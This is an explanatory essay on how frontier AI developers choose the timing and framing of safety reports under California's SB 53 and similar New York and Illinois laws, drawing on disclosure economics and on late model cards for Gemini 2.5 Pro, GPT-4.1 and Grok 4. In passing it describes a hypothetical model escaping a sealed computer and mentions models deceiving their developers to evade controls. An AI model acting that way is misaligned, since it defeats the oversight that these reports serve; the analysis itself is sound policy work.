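# How AI developers choose the timing and framing of required safety disclosures

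## What AI developers must publish and what they may choose

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish reports on the severe harm those models might do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Until 2026, American companies did this because they had promised to. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has required it, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect a year later. Under the European Union's separate rules, companies give a regulator a fuller document, the Model Report. The state laws require a report but specify much less about when it must appear and how it must present a result.

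That latitude matters because readers can interpret a correct number in more than one way. In a hypothetical test, a developer gives its new model 200 attempts to break out of a sealed-off computer, and the model succeeds in 6, an escape rate of 3 percent. The developer could accurately report that the previous model's rate was 12 percent, which would make the result look like good news. It could also accurately report that testers stopped each attempt after ten minutes and that the rate rose to 15 percent when they allowed an hour, which would make the same result look like a warning.

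### Models, tests and thresholds

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties. The accounting firm KPMG judged in *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) that only a few companies and models currently meet these thresholds, though the number could grow quickly before 2030.

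An evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can write working attack code, or how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives the person giving it instructions. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, also called a model card, which describes a single model and its safeguards. A safety framework, which SB 53 calls a "frontier AI framework", is the developer's own set of written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks across all its models. A framework relies mainly on risk thresholds, the levels of capability or behaviour at which the developer has committed to add safeguards or stop.

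The disclosures SB 53 requires concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. SB 53 does not require developers to report how often their models give bad medical advice or flatter users.

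### What SB 53 requires

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website for each new frontier model. Smaller companies' reports are mostly administrative: they must give a web address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow the framework. It may put all of this in a system card.

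The act leaves the word "summaries" vague. It lists no required tests, sets no minimum level of detail, and does not require developers to describe how they ran a test or how earlier models scored. It encourages companies to match the best practice in their industry but explicitly does not require them to. The legislature omitted these requirements deliberately. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the approach "very light-touch" and noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures.

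There is a serious case for this, because tests that were informative a year ago may be useless today, and a statute that listed them would become outdated. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that lawmakers should begin with compulsory disclosure because detailed rules cannot keep pace with the technology. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench bad policy if they act early but may leave the public exposed if they wait. According to the guide, SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later policy can use. The argument is good, but it depends on the evidence being fit for that use, and the companies that supply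 the evidence also largely decide what form it takes.

A developer must publish its report "before, or concurrently with" deploying the model. The act sets no minimum interval, so a report published at the same time as the model is on time. Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, copy or modify it, or combine it with other software. A company's own use of its model is therefore not deployment, even if thousands of its staff rely on the model for months. Giving an outsider access for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model is not deployment either.

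Suppose a company finishes a model in January and immediately starts using it internally. In March it lets a testing firm examine the model. In April it gives an early version to forty business customers who agree to send feedback, and in June it puts the model on general sale. The internal use and the testing do not trigger a report, and the general release clearly does. The April release is arguable. The customers are third parties using the model, but the company can say that its primary purpose was to get their feedback. The act does not define "primary purpose", so the deadline could differ by two months depending on whether the April release counts.

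Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

Developers update their models constantly, but the act requires a new report only for a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. It lets the companies decide what that phrase means. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it determines when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure, and no official has to approve the criterion. The developer must then follow it, since failing to comply with its own framework is a violation. It can change the criterion if it publishes the new framework and a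 justification within 30 days of the change, so a revised criterion can be in use before anyone outside the company has read it.

**What a developer may leave out.** A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules are reasonable safeguards against excessive redaction, but they are less effective for summaries, because leaving a result out of a summary doesn't count as a redaction and so doesn't have to be explained.

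**What a developer may not say.** The ban on "materially false or misleading" statements is the provision that bears most directly on framing. It covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and what a large frontier developer says about its compliance with its framework. The word "misleading" is important because a statement can mislead even when every figure in it is correct. The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

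If the developer of the model with the 3 percent escape rate knew about the 15 percent result and left it out, California's Attorney General could argue that the report misled readers about whether the model might evade control. The developer could reply that its standard test lasted ten minutes, that it had used the same limit for the previous model, and that it regarded the longer run as exploratory. All of this might be true. The Attorney General would have to show that the omission was material and then answer the claim of good faith, which would probably require internal documents or a witness. The act helps with witnesses by protecting employees responsible for handling the most serious safety incidents if they report a violation.

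Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that published a misleading report would break the law without facing the fine. According to the committee's analysis, legislators responded to opponents' objections by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, adding the good-faith exception, dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removing assessments of internal use from the public disclosures. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

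### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the original imposed broad obligations without adequate specificity, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027. The amended act is rather different from the original, and much of its text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's law nearly word for word, including the definition of deployment, the trigger for a report and the good-faith exception.

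Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same template and adds an annual outside audit. The table compares the disclosure duties. The Illinois penalties come from *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a summary of the signed act by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
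|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, some duties a year later |
| Trigger for a public report | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Same | Same |
| Deadline for that report | Before or at deployment | Same | Same |
| Audience for that report | The public, on the developer's website | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
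| Summaries of risk from internal use | To the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on a schedule the developer specifies | To an office in the Department of Financial Services, every three months or on a schedule the office agrees to | To the state emergency management agency, every three months or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | To the same New York office within 72 hours | To the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours |
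| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to alert the authorities to an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The rows marked "same" matter most for framing. A developer that meets California's requirements on timing and content has largely met those of the other two states. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. New York also gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, while SB 53 gives no California agency comparable power over what a transparency report contains. New York therefore looks the most likely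 of the three states to specify, without a new statute, how companies must present a result.

The engrossed Illinois bill, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, delays the duty to have a framework until 1 January 2028 but does not delay the duty to summarise assessments made under that framework. This first-year gap may not matter much in practice, because any large developer subject to SB 53 must already have a framework.

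### Federal preemption and enforcement

Congress could override these three state acts, and SB 53 provides that it gives way to any federal law that preempts it. The White House, which has been hostile to state regulation of AI, issued Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to limit "onerous and excessive" state laws and sent Congress legislative recommendations in March 2026. KPMG's August 2026 comparison left open whether the administration would use the order against the three acts.

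In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The same week OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then bar states from diverging from them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

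OpenAI's plan would keep something like the present reports but change who enforces them, while preemption without a federal replacement would make reporting voluntary again. These plans are drafts, so they don't preempt any state law. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still described SB 53 as being at the beginning of its implementation and the federal government as grappling with similar questions.

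Enforcement has not changed the position either, though it has begun to test how far the law reaches. At the end of September 2026, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) links the subpoena to an investigation of incidents arising from the company's models, including one involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The department also said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. A subpoena requires a company to hand over evidence but does not determine whether it broke the law.

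SB 53 also probably does not apply to the incident. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that it does not, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the narrower scope was a mistake. Under the law's definitions, a critical safety incident generally requires a death, an injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. The one exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage can therefore fall outside every category.

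### Promises before 2026

Some of the best-known disputes over AI safety reports predate SB 53, so they cannot be judged by that law. Developers in the United States were then working under voluntary promises. The first notable set came in July 2023, when seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, told the White House they would publish reports on significant new models.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Sixteen companies initially signed them, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised to be open with the public about how they implemented the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information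 to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The commitments set no deadline for publishing the report on a particular model, and no regulator could enforce them or fine companies for breaking them.

The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them were reporting consistently or sufficiently. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly says that much of the act codifies practices the big companies already claimed to follow.

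The complaint a critic can make depends on the release date. A developer that launched a model in 2025 and published the system card weeks later may have broken a promise, but it did not breach SB 53. A large developer that did the same with a new frontier model in 2026 may have broken a promise and breached the act. The act also makes the commitments in a developer's framework enforceable, because departing from the framework is a violation. Commitments made in a blog post or an interview are generally not enforceable. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to write frameworks that promise less.

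### Timing, selective context and metric design

Within these rules, a developer still makes three choices that affect what readers conclude. The first is timing. A developer can satisfy the law by publishing its report when it releases the model or six weeks earlier, but only the earlier report lets outsiders check the results before the public is using the model. A report published on launch day also competes with the product for attention.

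Selective context means choosing which comparisons, caveats, model versions and rules to present beside a result. A developer must summarize the assessments it made under its framework. If its researchers found something worrying in a test outside the framework, no clause specifically requires the company to mention it, and only the ban on misleading statements could keep the company from leaving it out.

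Metric design comes before either. The developer decides what to measure, how to score it, what counts as passing, and how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its thresholds but does not set them. In the invented case, the model escaped in 3 percent of attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one escape in ten tries is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26 percent. A developer with a threshold of 5 percent per attempt can report that the model passed, even though the same model would fail a threshold of 5 percent per ten attempts.

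## Why truthful reports can mislead

In laboratory experiments, readers are much less suspicious of selective reporting than a well-known argument in economics requires. According to the argument, readers who know that a company controls the timing, context and metrics of its report would allow for those choices so thoroughly that the company would volunteer almost everything it knows. If this held for AI developers, the gaps in SB 53 would matter little, because a developer that used them would only make readers suspicious.

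### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in separate papers in 1981, and economists call its conclusion unravelling. Suppose five developers each put a model through the same safety test, and the scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the safest. Readers know the five scores but not which developer got which. Each developer wants readers to rate its model as highly as possible, and it can either publish its true score or stay silent. Readers rate a silent developer at the average score of all the developers they expect to be silent.

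1. If all five stay silent, readers rate each of them at 3. The developers that scored 4 and 5 would do better by publishing, so they publish.
2. Readers can now work out that the silent developers scored 1, 2 and 3, and they rate each of them at 2. The developer that scored 3 therefore publishes.
3. The remaining scores, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so the developer that scored 2 publishes.
4. Only the developer that scored 1 is still silent, and readers know its score anyway.

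If companies really behaved like this, governments would hardly need to require disclosure. As Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) point out in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, it would be enough to ensure that whatever companies disclose is true and that disclosing it costs little. SB 53's ban on false and misleading statements would then achieve most of what its reporting duties are meant to achieve.

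Unravelling depends on several assumptions, however. Jin and colleagues review research on how it can fail, as do Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?* The main assumptions are these:

- Readers can trust that whatever a company discloses is true.
- Disclosure costs little. If it is expensive, a company with a fairly good result may keep quiet to save money, and silence stops being clear evidence of a bad result.
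- Readers know that the company has a result. If it might never have run the test, its silence might be innocent, and a company can take advantage of this by choosing not to test.
- Readers can understand what the company discloses.
- The company thinks only about the present result. If it publishes a good result this year, it will find it harder to explain its silence after a bad one next year, so it may prefer never to start.
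- Readers draw the right conclusion from silence, which means that they assume the worst.

California's SB 53 does not list required tests, so a reader who finds no result for a particular danger often cannot tell whether the developer got a bad result or never tested for it. Disclosing details can also be dangerous, since an account of how a model helps with weapons might help somebody build one.

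### How readers respond to silence

Jin, Luca and Martin tested the last assumption using a game where the other assumptions held. In each round, a computer shows a secret number to one player, the sender. The sender can reveal the number to a second player, the receiver, or stay silent, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher guess. If unravelling worked, senders would reveal every number except possibly the lowest, and receivers who saw nothing would guess the lowest.

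The players went through 45 rounds, with a new anonymous partner each time. They switched between the two roles at random, so they all had a chance to see why a sender might hide a low number. Even so, senders kept hiding low numbers, and receivers kept guessing too high when they saw nothing. Many receivers guessed far above the average hidden number. The version published in a journal, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), adds that senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average. Senders hid low numbers largely because they correctly expected receivers to guess too high.

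Farina and Leccese built on the same game, using numbers from 1 to 5. Senders revealed 57.2 percent of all numbers but only 16.5 percent of the 1s and 2s. The computer was equally likely to draw each number, so these rates imply that nearly four in five of the hidden numbers were a 1 or a 2. Receivers who saw nothing still guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers, almost as if they had learned nothing from the sender's silence.

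In a second version of the game, each sender had two numbers and could reveal both, one or neither. This is closer to a system card, which gives results for many tests and may omit others. A receiver who sees only one number has strong reason to suspect that the missing one is bad. Senders expected receivers to infer this, and they revealed 33.4 percent of the 1s and 2s, about twice as many as before. But receivers didn't infer it, and their guesses about missing numbers stayed close to 3. A reader who finds cyberattack results in a system card but nothing about deception could make the same mistake and assume that the model is about average at whatever the card leaves out.

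Jin and colleagues tried three ways of making receivers more sceptical. Telling them the true number after every round worked, but the economists do not think this is a realistic policy in most settings. It would be like telling diners a restaurant's hygiene grade after they had eaten. Telling receivers the average of the numbers that senders had revealed made no difference. Telling them how often senders had revealed each number did help, because they could then see that silent senders usually had low numbers. Receivers' guesses improved, and senders began to reveal more.

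The equivalent for AI would be a public record of how often developers publish good results and how often they publish bad ones. Outside readers of system cards could not compile it, because they do not have access to the unpublished results.

### Truthful reports that are hard to read

SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize its assessments, but the developer can choose how easy the summary is to follow. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) studied this choice in *Complex Disclosure*, using a version of the game in which senders had to report the truth but could make it laborious to read.

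The secret number now ran from 1 to 10, and the sender chose how many numbers the report would contain, from 1 to 20. A sender with a 4 could show "4", or could have the computer generate a table of up to 20 positive and negative numbers that added to 4. The receiver had 60 seconds to read the report and guess the secret number. The main sessions involved 294 people at a Harvard Business School laboratory. None were over 25, and 72 percent were undergraduates. They played 30 rounds, and after each one both players learned the true number, the length of the report and the receiver's guess.

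By the logic of unravelling, here too, everyone with a number above 1 should report it plainly if receivers assume the worst about long reports. But senders used more than five numbers over half the time, and the worse their number was, the longer they made the report. More than 72 percent of reports contained at least fifteen numbers when the secret number was 1 or 2, while more than 72 percent contained five or fewer when it was 9 or 10.

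Long reports misled receivers only slightly on average. When a report contained at least fifteen numbers, the true total averaged 3.7 and receivers guessed 4.2. That gap was enough to make obfuscation profitable. Senders with a 2 could expect to earn 71 percent more than they would have if every receiver had known the number. Senders with a 1 could have earned much more than they did, mainly because some reported it plainly instead of using a long report.

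Naivety and overconfidence are both plausible explanations for the receivers' mistakes. Suppose a receiver adds up twenty numbers and gets 6. Senders mostly use long reports for low numbers, and the receiver may have made an arithmetic mistake, so the best guess is probably a little below 6. A naive receiver guesses 6 because they don't realize that senders tend to hide low numbers in long reports. An overconfident receiver does realize this, but still guesses 6 because they feel sure of their sum.

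Because both mistakes can produce the same guess, Jin and colleagues questioned the players afterwards. On average, the players said they would expect a number of about 2.5 behind a report of sixteen to twenty numbers. The true average was 3.6, and their guesses during the game had averaged 4.2. They were too pessimistic about long reports in general but too optimistic about the ones they read during the game, which looks more like overconfidence than naivety. The economists also tested 160 of the players on four of these long sums. About 64 percent got at least three right, while 72.5 percent thought they had.

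A statistical model of fully naive receivers and one of overconfident receivers both fitted the guesses much better than a model of receivers with neither fault. The overconfidence model fitted very slightly better than the naivety model. Its average log-likelihood was −1.27, compared with −1.29 for naivety and −1.55 for the model with neither, where a figure closer to zero means a better fit.

In 2018 the economists favoured overconfidence, but the published abstract of *Complex Disclosure* leaves both explanations open. That caution seems right to me because the two models are so close and the players described their beliefs only after thirty rounds of practice.

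A warning that companies bury bad results in long reports would help naive readers. Overconfident readers already know this, so they would gain more from a plainer report or from having a second person check their interpretation.

In the silence game, feedback telling receivers the truth after each round eventually pushed senders towards full disclosure. In the complexity game, senders kept obfuscating even though every main session included this feedback. By the end of the thirty rounds, receivers overestimated by about half a point less on long reports than they had at the start. But senders were learning too, and those with the lowest numbers made their reports longer as the game went on. Receivers in separate sessions without feedback made mistakes of about the same size on long reports, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from feedback rather than practice.

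### Choosing a test that most models pass

In both games, the secret number existed before the sender decided how to present it. An AI developer also designs the test that produces the number. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses what a sender can gain from choosing the test alone, when the sender must report the result honestly and the reader knows which test was chosen.

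"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who decides which witnesses and forensic tests to use and must report the full outcome to a judge. Only 30 percent of defendants are guilty, yet by choosing the right investigation the prosecutor can get a perfectly rational judge to convict 60 percent. The same arithmetic applies when an AI developer chooses which safety tests to run on a model and must report the full results.

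Suppose that 30 of every 100 models are safe and that neither the developer nor the reader knows which. The reader, who might be a regulator or a large customer, accepts a model if it has at least a 50 percent chance of being safe. The developer wants the reader to accept as many models as possible, and it can choose between tests that let through different numbers of unsafe models.

| Test | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Chance that a passing model is safe | Models the reader accepts |
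|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | None | None | No model passes; each has a 30% chance | 0 of 100 |
| Fully revealing | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 100% | 30 of 100 |
| Lenient | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 | 50% | 60 of 100 |
| Too lenient | 30 of 30 | 40 of 70 | 43% | 0 of 100 |

The lenient test passes every safe model and 3 in 7 of the unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passing model is safe is

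0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

which is just enough for the reader to accept it. If the test let through even slightly more unsafe models, the chance would fall below 50 percent and the reader would reject everything.

The developer reports every result truthfully, including failures. The reader knows that 3 in 7 unsafe models pass the test and that the developer chose it for that reason. Accepting a passing model is still reasonable, because a 50 percent chance that it is safe meets the reader's standard.

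The developer gains by choosing a test that only unsafe models fail. A failing model is then certain to be unsafe, but the developer loses nothing because the reader would have rejected that model without a test. Bayes' rule requires only that the reader's estimates of the chance that a model is safe still average 30 percent after the test. They do, because 60 percent of models end up with a 50 percent chance of being safe and 40 percent with a zero percent chance.

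The reader gains nothing from the lenient test. With no test, the reader rejects all 100 models and is right about the 70 unsafe ones. With the lenient test, the reader is right to accept 30 models and to reject 40, which is again 70 correct decisions. Only the fully revealing test would do better.

The stricter the reader, the fewer models the developer can get accepted. In this example, the largest share it can get accepted is 30 percent divided by the chance of safety the reader requires. A reader who required a 90 percent chance would accept at most 33 models in 100, only 3 more than under the fully revealing test.

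A developer could end up with a lenient test through ordinary design choices, such as a short time limit or a generous passing threshold.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their result holds even if the sender can withhold the outcome, as long as anything it reports is verifiable and the reader knows which test it ran. A rational reader would treat silence about a known test as a failure, just as in the unravelling argument. They give drug trials as an example where readers can know the test, because researchers must register the design before enrolling patients.

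SB 53 doesn't require a developer to describe how it ran a test, so a reader may see a pass without knowing how many unsafe models would also have passed. A reader who wrongly assumes that the test is fully revealing will treat every pass as proof of safety, although a model that passes the lenient test has only a 50 percent chance of being safe. The developer also has no reason to stop at a test that passes 3 in 7 unsafe models. It could use one that every model passes and truthfully report each pass, and the reader would accept all 100 models, including the 70 unsafe ones.

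A suspicious reader would make the opposite assumption, that every model passes, and would learn nothing from a pass. That would be unfair to a developer with a demanding test, so the developer would have a good reason to publish the test's design. This is unravelling applied to methods instead of results, and it again depends on readers being suspicious enough.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* deals with the case in between, where the reader cannot tell whether the sender influenced a report.

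*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a central bank that sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes publishes whatever the country's leader wants. If there were similarly a 10 percent chance that the developer had arranged for the model to pass regardless of its safety, 34 unsafe models would pass under the lenient test instead of 30. The chance that a passing model is safe would drop to 47 percent, and a reader who knew about the possible interference would reject every passing model. To persuade the reader again, the developer would have to tighten its official test so that about 36 percent of unsafe models passed it instead of 43 percent. If the chance of interference rose above 43 percent, no official test would be strict enough to persuade the reader.

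### From students to expert readers

The persuasion result holds even when readers make no mistakes, so expertise does not protect them. A developer can benefit from a lenient test when the reader makes a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to buy or approve a model. It would gain nothing if the outcome it cared about changed in exact proportion to the reader's estimate of the risk, as an insurance premium might.

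The two experiments are a less certain guide to expert readers. The players were mostly young, the stakes were small, and in the complexity game they had a minute to do a tedious sum. A specialist in biological weapons who reads a system card has more time, knows which tests are usual and may notice when one is missing. Specialists can also discuss what they read and publish criticism, so one careful reader can alert many others. A developer that omits something specialists know to look for would probably find it harder to mislead them than the experiments suggest.

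In other ways the players had an easier task than the specialist. They knew the sender had a number, knew exactly what the sender wanted, and had played the sender's part themselves. A plain report was always possible in the complexity game, so a long one was suspicious. But a system card may be long simply because the developer ran many tests, so readers can infer little from its length. Players in the game's main sessions also learned the true number after every round, whereas someone who reads a safety report may wait years to find out whether the model was as safe as it seemed, or never find out. Companies also have far more resources than students to work out which presentation suits them.

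The problem seems to extend beyond students in laboratories. Farina and Leccese cite studies in which food companies withheld nutritional information, restaurants withheld hygiene grades and managers withheld information from investors. They also cite an experiment in which senders still failed to disclose everything when the receiver was a computer that could not be naive. Some withholding may therefore happen because senders fail to think the game through, and more sceptical readers would not entirely prevent it.

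Professional readers make mistakes too. Investors pay less attention to earnings news released on a Friday, and favourable wording in reports of drug trials can sway doctors. Jin and colleagues give the example of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. Its official filings disclosed its creative accounting, but the information was buried in thousands of pages that few readers could understand.

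## Models released before or without a safety report

In 2025 and 2026, Google and OpenAI repeatedly released models that no published safety report yet covered, usually giving a reason. Google called one model experimental and said that an older evaluation covered another. OpenAI said that one model was not at the frontier, and that a Pro version was the same model as one it had already reported on.

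SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so it did not apply to the releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 Pro, or xAI's Grok 4. It did apply to Google's update of Deep Think in February 2026 and to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4 Pro in March. Applying the act to the earlier releases can only show how far the same reasons would justify a late or missing report now.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

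On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, which it advertised as its most capable model yet, for free without publishing anything about its safety tests. *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* gives this date. It is a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group that later published British lawmakers' complaint about the release. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental".

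A Google spokesperson also told *Fortune* on 2 April that the company had run internal evaluations of the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The spokesperson did not say whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had examined the model.

Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, when it relabelled the model a "preview". PauseAI describes the preview as essentially the same model. The card was six pages long and did not mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. A longer technical report followed in June.

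Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". It lacked important results, such as whether testers could trick the model into giving instructions for a biological weapon. Bankston offered two explanations, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Google might not have finished its tests, or it might have finished them and decided to hold back the results until all its users had the model. Google's statement about testing before release fits the second explanation better, but Google did not say which dangers the tests covered.

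Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out fine-tuned versions, which are trained further for a purpose such as coding and can behave very differently from the original model.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they wanted Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish reports on a set timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model. Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, replied that it was keeping its promises and that its models undergo checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other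 outside testers, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This answered a question *Fortune* had asked the company in April.

PauseAI accuses Google of breaking two of the promises it made in Seoul. One was to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google says it did, and publishing the report late doesn't prove that it didn't. The other was to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment. PauseAI has a better case here, because Google declined to answer a direct question and didn't mention the outside testers in its first model card. But the promise had no deadline, so Google could say its answer in August fulfilled it.

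SB 53 would have set a deadline if Google used more than 10^26 operations to train the model. The act has no exception for experimental or preview releases. It does exempt access given primarily for developing or evaluating a model, and Google could have said that it mainly wanted feedback. That claim would be believable if only a few dozen testers under contract had access, but it is hard to believe of a free product that Google promoted as beating its competitors and made widely available to American college students. The card would therefore probably have been due on 25 March. The lawmakers' definition would have removed the doubt, since it depends only on who can use the model, whatever the company's purpose.

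### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, and said the model performed better than some of its existing models, particularly at programming. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" (excerpted in AllSides, 2025). The company argued that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models on 16 April with a system card.

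If a stronger model stays below a developer's risk thresholds, a weaker one probably does too, and a separate report might add little. But o3's better scores on many benchmarks don't show that it was more capable in every dangerous area. A weaker model may also refuse harmful requests less reliably, because refusals depend on how the developer trained it. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose evaluation had found some risks below the company's thresholds. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed them.

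OpenAI was comparing GPT-4.1 with its own best models. But SB 53 defines a frontier model only by the computation used in training, so even a company's third-best model can qualify. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4.1, so outsiders cannot tell whether the act would have covered it.

If it had, the comparison with o3 would not have excused OpenAI from publishing a report. The report might have had little to summarize, though, if OpenAI's framework did not call for a full assessment of a model weaker than the company's best.

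**Grok 4.** xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025 and gave no reason. Nolan (2025) reported on 17 July, in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, that the company had not answered *Fortune*'s questions about whether a system card existed or would appear. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and directs the Center for AI Safety, said the company had run evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked which evaluations xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

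xAI published a model card in August. It had never signed the White House commitments of 2023, but it had signed the ones in Seoul. Under SB 53 a large developer in xAI's position would have to publish its results by release day, and an adviser's assurance that tests had taken place would not be enough.

### The updated Gemini 3 Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models explore several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. Google had treated it as worth checking separately. In August 2025, the company published a model card for an earlier version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*. When it launched Gemini 3 that November, it gave safety testers access to the new Deep Think before subscribers got it, according to Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*.

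On 12 February 2026 Google released what it called a major upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think but published no new safety evaluation. *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported that the upgrade scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether a model can solve unfamiliar logic puzzles. Google AI Ultra subscribers could use the upgrade the same day, and Google invited selected researchers and businesses to try it through its API.

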